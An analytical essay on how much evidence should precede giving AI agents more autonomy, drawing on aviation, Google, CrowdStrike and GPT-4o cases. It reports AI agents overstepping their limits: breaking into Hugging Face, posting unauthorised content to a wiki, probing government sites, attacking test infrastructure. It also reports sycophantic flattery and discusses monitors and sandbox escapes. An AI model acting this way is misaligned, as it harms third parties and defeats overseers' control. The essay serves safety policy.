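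The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. Running out of fuel stops both engines, and a low shutdown rate is no evidence that a plane won't run out. The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that landed without power, one in 1983 because it had taken on too little fuel and one in 2001 because its crew didn't know about a leak. The FAA called these landings extremely lucky rather than treating them as proof that the aircraft were safe, and the 2007 rule requires a warning when the remaining fuel falls below what the flight needs.

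The FAA also created a way to skip the waiting period. Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval from delivery, before it had any service record. Under "Early ETOPS", a manufacturer can get approval by fixing the problems of its earlier aircraft, running long tests and taking the test engine apart afterwards. European regulators were less convinced and kept their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year. Early approval depends much more on prior confidence in the design, which is easier to justify for the latest in a long line of airliners than for a new kind of AI agent.

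### Google's error budgets and planned outages

Google also ties new releases to a service's record by agreeing in advance how much failure to tolerate, a practice from site reliability engineering. If the target is to answer 99.999% of requests successfully in a quarter, the other 0.001% is the *error budget*, and a fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses up a fifth of it. When the budget runs low, developers slow down or reverse releases and spend more time on testing and repairs. Google notes that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

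An error budget makes the expansion claim a policy, because developers may take more risks when the service has been doing well. This seems sensible for common, mild failures, since a team that never uses its budget may be holding back useful improvements. But a simple count of errors doesn't measure how serious each one is. Google compares a contacts application that fails to show some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Google would take the second application offline while fixing it, even if both had the same number of failed requests. Teams can also loosen a target that delays too many launches. That may be reasonable, but doing it often enough could become normalization of deviance.

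Google's Chubby service helps programs on many computers coordinate, for example by agreeing which of them is in charge. Its global version failed so rarely that other teams built services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and users often noticed. Google's engineers now take Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real faults haven't already brought its availability down to the target. Teams that have come to depend on it too heavily then find out soon after making the mistake.

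This supports the expansion claim, since Google concluded that other teams relied on Chubby more because it rarely failed. It also shows how a good record can make a failure more damaging even if the system hasn't changed. Google didn't compare Chubby with less reliable services, but it was confident enough in its conclusion to interrupt a working system every few months.

Planned outages work because a short interruption does little harm and engineers can end it at any time. A company could switch off an AI agent for a day to find out whether its staff can still do the work. It couldn't safely make the agent delete a live database, but it could practise recovering from a deletion on a copy.

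### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that starts early when a computer boots and has deep access to the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

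CrowdStrike already used a staged rollout for its main program. Its own staff tried each new version first, followed by early adopters and then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it didn't stage updates to its detection rules, which list suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. CrowdStrike used these updates to respond quickly to new attacks, and delaying them would have left customers exposed for longer.

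In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but its program supplied values for only 20 of them. In testing, and in the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April, the last field accepted anything, so the program never read the missing value. One of the two rules released on 19 July did check that field, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. An automatic checker had approved the rule because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

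CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the release to the tests before the first rule in March, trust in the automatic checker, and the success of the earlier rules. Companies rarely put in writing that past success contributed to a decision that went badly wrong, so this is valuable evidence for the expansion claim. But it doesn't show that CrowdStrike had become less careful over those months, because its policy seems to have been to test the first rule of each type more thoroughly than later ones.

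The earlier releases provided no evidence about the 21st field, so a hundred more similar rules would have made CrowdStrike more confident without making the next release any safer.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught this failure, since computers crashed soon after they received the update. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 0.1% of the affected machines first and waited an hour, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that helped only computers that hadn't yet received it. The others needed repairs, for which Microsoft published manual instructions, and the number of working Windows installations took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level. A rollback plan therefore has to cover machines that have already failed.

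According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), new rules now go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. The company also tests all new rules and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on a small group of users, but the trial did not reveal that the update had made the model *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

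OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update did well in most tests before release, and that the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between good results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

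A bigger trial might have made things worse. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. If people tend to like a model that flatters them, a larger group would only have made OpenAI more certain that the update was good.

The rollout to everyone began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse its update much more easily than CrowdStrike could, though it couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. A week-long rollout might have spared most users, but only if the problem would still have been obvious with fewer people using the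 model.

This case supports the simplest form of the expansion claim, since good early results led OpenAI to release the update widely despite a warning. It isn't evidence for the per-use claim, because the update was presumably just as sycophantic during the trial. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, ignoring their unease was more reasonable than it now looks.

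OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over this kind of concern even when the figures look good, and that it will test for sycophancy before release. It also plans to let volunteers try some models earlier. These changes are sensible, but a test for sycophancy won't detect other problems that nobody has thought to measure.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI had made staged release well known among AI companies six years earlier. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It published only a version with 124 million, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse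 by then. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version's text.

The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI couldn't recall a version once people had downloaded it. Nine months with little reported misuse were also weak evidence about the full model, because people who run disinformation campaigns don't announce them and might have been waiting for a better model. OpenAI didn't fully control the timetable either, since two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2 in August.

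By 2026, companies were also restricting who could use their most capable models. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards, while Mythos is only for organisations that apply to use it for work such as cybersecurity or biomedical research. Since Anthropic runs the model itself, it can cut off a user who abuses it, which OpenAI couldn't do with GPT-2.

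But these organisations are probably more careful than the general public and have less reason to misuse the model, so a good record with them would be weak evidence that Anthropic could safely offer Mythos to everyone. Fable's record wouldn't settle the question either, because it comes from a model with its safeguards on, much as Uber's 50,000 trips in Tempe came from cars with an operator inside. Restricting which customers get a model also doesn't prevent harm before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing.

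## Deployment rules for frontier agents

Choosing which customers may use a powerful model still leaves open how much freedom they, or the developer's own staff, should give it. The evidence suggests six rules for anyone deciding on an expansion step:

1. Demand more evidence the worse the harm that the step could allow.
2. Limit the damage an agent can do before relying on its measured reliability.
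3. Count near misses against the record.
4. Plant errors to keep supervisors alert.
5. Give the decision to someone outside the team that benefits from it.
6. Write down in advance what would lead to a withdrawal of autonomy.

Nobody seems to have tested the six together, and some have much better support than others.

### Evidence and possible damage

An agent should need a longer record of clean tasks when a failure could do more damage, and the rule of three shows how much longer. After n tasks without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If a single failure can cause a loss of at most S, the expected loss over the next m tasks is then at most 3mS/n. An owner who will accept an expected loss of B therefore needs about 3mS/B clean tasks, and needs a thousand times as many if S is a thousand times larger.

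No feasible record of good performance is long enough to show that the worst failures are sufficiently unlikely, so the owner needs another kind of evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

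Besides the testing and delay it requires, the rule's main difficulty is that nobody can name the worst outcome. A general-purpose agent with internet access might conceivably cause almost anything, so taken literally, the rule would forbid nearly every step. It is workable only if it refers to the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow. Even then, owners can be wrong about what those permissions allow, as PocketOS's founder was about the credential that could delete his database.

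Capping the damage a failure can cause (S) reduces the evidence needed, because halving S halves the required track record. An owner can make actions reversible, limit spending, and give the agent access only to what its task requires. These limits work even if nobody notices a rare failure in time. Drivers' response to seat belts suggests that people offset less than half of this kind of protection by taking more risks.

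Srivastava and Sah argue that owners of highly automated systems should spend more of their safety budget on controls over what gets executed. Their Knight Capital example does not clearly support this. They estimate that a five-minute halt and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the firm's expected loss to about $74 million, while better testing and a gradual release would have cut it to $45 million. Both figures rest on assumptions, including a 98% chance of failure that they inferred from a single failure after it had happened.

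Strict limits are expensive and can fail. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and from its other networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model still gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September. OpenAI then had teams of agents test its restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. So owners need to test limits as they would any other safeguard. They also can't make every useful action reversible, since nobody can fully undo an agent's payments to suppliers or messages to customers.

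### Near misses and planted errors

If an agent avoided serious harm only by luck, the owner should count the event as a failure. One failure in n tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the owner needs a record 58% longer to support the same step. If a safeguard stopped the agent, the event is evidence that the safeguard works, but it still counts against the agent. In the experiments with NASA staff, participants judged a lucky manager much as they judged a successful one, which suggests that people won't count lucky escapes as failures unless a rule requires it.

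OpenAI reports that by 4 July 2026, sustained activity by agents had caused an outage in one of its internal systems. Staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and resumed cybersecurity evaluations. Those repairs were necessary, but under this rule the agents would also have needed a new run of good results before regaining the same freedom.

One danger is that people will stop reporting near misses. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI has since set up a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

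In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. A company could likewise count a near miss against the agent but never against the employee who noticed it. A team that wants to expand the agent's deployment would still be tempted to stop looking for near misses.

The practice of planting errors comes from airport security. In *threat image projection*, software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. It is hard to show that this helps screeners find real weapons, because airports seldom learn how many the screeners missed.

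Laboratory evidence is better. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make people better at catching rare targets, and most failed. Brief retraining with common targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods with rare targets and no feedback. Rarity made people less willing to report a target, not less able to tell targets from other objects. Planted errors therefore probably lead to more false alarms as well as more catches.

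Nobody seems to have published a test of regularly planting errors for people who approve agents' actions. In its experiment with dangerous commands, Anthropic planted just one per session. Planted errors can also measure how much reviewers catch, even if they don't make anyone more alert. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. This would help an owner estimate the chance that a failure leads to harm, a term in Srivastava and Sah's formula that public incident data can't supply.

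Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, and the company has to make sure that a planted command can't do anything if someone approves it. A more serious objection is that the company can plant only the errors it has thought of. Reviewers who catch familiar mistakes may still miss a new kind, and their good scores could lead the company to expand deployment too far.

### Who decides, and when to withdraw autonomy

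OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts, and Google's error budgets work only if reliability engineers can stop a launch. Both cases suggest that cautious people need the authority to stop a launch as well as a chance to comment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which also has commercial reasons to launch, makes the final decision on whether to accept the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

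Safety staff may also lose influence when a company reorganises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Outsiders can find problems that insiders have missed. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this by late October, according to Reuters. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. Their role is to evaluate and doesn't include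 a veto.

An independent decision-maker has a bias too. Someone who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful deployments will probably refuse too many deployments. Requiring a written estimate of the benefits lost to each delay would help a little. Small companies may have nobody independent to make the decision, so they would need sensible limits built into the products they buy.

Rules for withdrawing autonomy matter most when staff are under pressure, as Knight's were when their uncertainty let faulty software keep trading. For its most serious monitoring alerts, OpenAI now requires its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, and false alarms interrupt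 legitimate work.

OpenAI's framework also has a threshold for slowing development. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework then required OpenAI to slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards.

But written criteria cover only the failures that someone foresaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff with limited access to it saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, so the company suspended access. It built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards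 over the next several weeks, but it gave no count of sessions, so this is weak evidence about rare failures.

A broad criterion, such as any action the user had not authorised, would have covered that behaviour. But broader criteria depend more on the judgement that written rules are supposed to replace.

### A coding agent's path to live systems

Suppose a company expects a coding agent to do 1,000 tasks next month and will accept an expected loss of up to $3,000. With these invented figures, the number of clean tasks it needs happens to equal the largest possible loss in dollars.

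| What the agent may do | Largest loss from one failure | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read code and suggest changes | $100 | 100 |
| Edit code in a test environment | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| Make reversible live changes that reach 1% of customers | $5,000 | 5,000 |
| Change or delete anything in the live system | $10 million | 10 million |

At 1,000 tasks a month, the company could collect the evidence for limited live changes in five months. The evidence for unlimited access would take more than 800 years, so the company should either prevent the agent from deleting data or delay every deletion long enough for someone to reverse it. It can also shorten the five months by tightening the limit. If losses are proportional to the number of customers affected, changes that reach only 0.2% of customers would need one month of clean results.

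The tasks have to resemble the new work. Reading 5,000 files without a mistake is hardly any evidence that an agent can safely change a live database. Before the third step, the agent should practise on a copy of the live system, or draft changes for engineers to check and apply to the live system themselves.

Suppose that during this practice the agent tries to use a credential that has nothing to do with its task, and only an unrelated fault stops it. The company loses nothing, but it should count the attempt as a near miss, which raises the number of tasks it needs from 5,000 to about 7,900. It should also find out why the agent could reach the credential. If it changes the agent substantially to fix this, the earlier results are weaker evidence.

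Each month, the reliability team plants 50 harmless but dangerous-looking changes among those awaiting review. The head of that team decides on each step, rather than the manager whose product launch depends on the agent. The company also agrees beforehand to return the agent to the test environment the same day if it touches a system outside its task, or if reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the 50 planted changes.

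PocketOS's agent was officially at the second step but actually at the fourth, so checking what it was able to do would have helped more than a longer pilot.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and September

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back a larger run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

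After the July incident, OpenAI also introduced a test that gave models very hard security tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The near-miss rule is meant to encourage this use of an incident as evidence for the next decision, though a clean result is less reassuring if a model can tell that it is being tested.

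OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. Reuters instead links the pause to the research model that gained internet access. Training resumed on 1 October.

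OpenAI paused in September even though the incidents on government sites didn't appear to expose any private information, which is a fairly good example of taking near misses seriously. But it did poorly at setting criteria in advance, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which outsiders can't check. It may have needed a second pause so soon because the first repairs were inadequate, or because better monitoring had revealed problems it would once have missed.

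Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped some of its work. Nolan (2026) reports that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. The two companies' pauses affected training and testing, but agents' roles mostly expand after release, when customers give them more to do.

### Permission modes and autonomy certificates

Customers mostly control coding agents through permission modes. In Claude Code, users can limit the agent to making plans, let it edit files without asking, rely on auto mode's automatic review, or skip permission checks. OpenAI's Codex also has automatic review. With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a task and ask the user to review an action before continuing. For customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops instead.

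These controls apply to single actions, not to the decision to give an agent more freedom. A new user can choose the freest mode on the first day, without any track record. Vendors could limit that mode to isolated environments or to users whose separate backups they have confirmed. This would limit the damage without adding another prompt to every task.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a more formal system, with five levels of autonomy defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does most of the planning and calls on the agent for help. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs or switch the agent off. A developer can choose a low level of autonomy even for a very capable agent.

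Under their proposal, an outside body would test an agent and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, tools or working environment changed. This renewal requirement comes close to regulating expansion steps, because giving an agent access to a new database would require another outside review, though minor updates could get a quicker one.

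The certificate would limit an agent's autonomy but not the damage it could do. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can use only a calculator may safely run unattended, while one with many powerful tools may frequently ask for advice. The second agent could still do far more harm. Their conditions for renewal also don't cover increases in scale, so an owner could give the same agent a hundred times as many tasks under the old certificate.

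Feng and colleagues' suggested test has a similar weakness. It starts with the agent working alone and adds human help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The test measures how much help the agent needs to do the job, but not how much supervision it needs to prevent a rare disaster. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that succeeded 95% of the time alone would qualify for the highest level, even if some of its failures were catastrophic. They also leave open how to stop people approving actions without thinking.

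### What the law asks

American rules for frontier AI mainly cover documents, incidents and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

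According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know those standards.

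None of these measures specifies what evidence a company needs before it gives an agent more autonomy, users or access. They also apply to the companies that develop frontier models, but customers such as PocketOS make many of those decisions. The laws focus on harms much larger than the loss of a small company's database. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's compliance document, which covers California's law, defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

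SB 53 could still have an indirect effect. Developers' frameworks must address catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the state can seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. If a developer wrote rules for expansion steps into its framework, the state could enforce them, but this also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

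### The case for moving faster

Critics of slow expansion can point out that human approval often gives little protection, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught even less after dozens of harmless requests. More approval requests could therefore make agents less safe, by using up people's attention or leading them to turn off checks entirely. This is a strong argument against making approval the main safeguard. It supports using damage limits and automatic review, and keeping human approval for rare actions that are hard to undo.

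Delaying deployment can also lead to injuries and deaths. By Waymo's figures, about 31 additional injury crashes occur for every 10 million miles that people drive because its cars aren't available. Holding back agents may similarly harm computer security. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defending systems against attack. While testing its own defences, the company also discovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, which Brotli's developers could then fix for everyone. An owner who considers only what an agent might break will overlook such benefits.

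Using a model also reveals failures that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. But OpenAI found them in a small, closely monitored deployment, which all six rules would allow. Learning from use is therefore a much better reason to start deployment early than to expand it quickly.

Competition is a harder problem. A company that waits may lose work to a less careful rival, and total harm could then rise. Suppose new rules halve a company's risk per task, and its rival's risk per task is twice the company's original risk. The rules reduce total harm if the company loses less than a third of its work to the rival. A precaution that adds little expense or delay would lose the company much less work than that, but waiting a year in a fast-moving market might lose it more.

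Governments could reduce the pressure by imposing the same rules on everyone, but President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

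The pauses of 2026 suggest that leading developers can tolerate stopping for a few weeks, at least when a public incident has just embarrassed them. They don't show that a company could hold back for a year while its rivals continued. The argument from competition is weaker for most businesses that use agents, because the most useful precautions are such a small burden. A company that makes booking software would be unlikely to lose customers by keeping its backups separate and delaying deletions for 48 hours.
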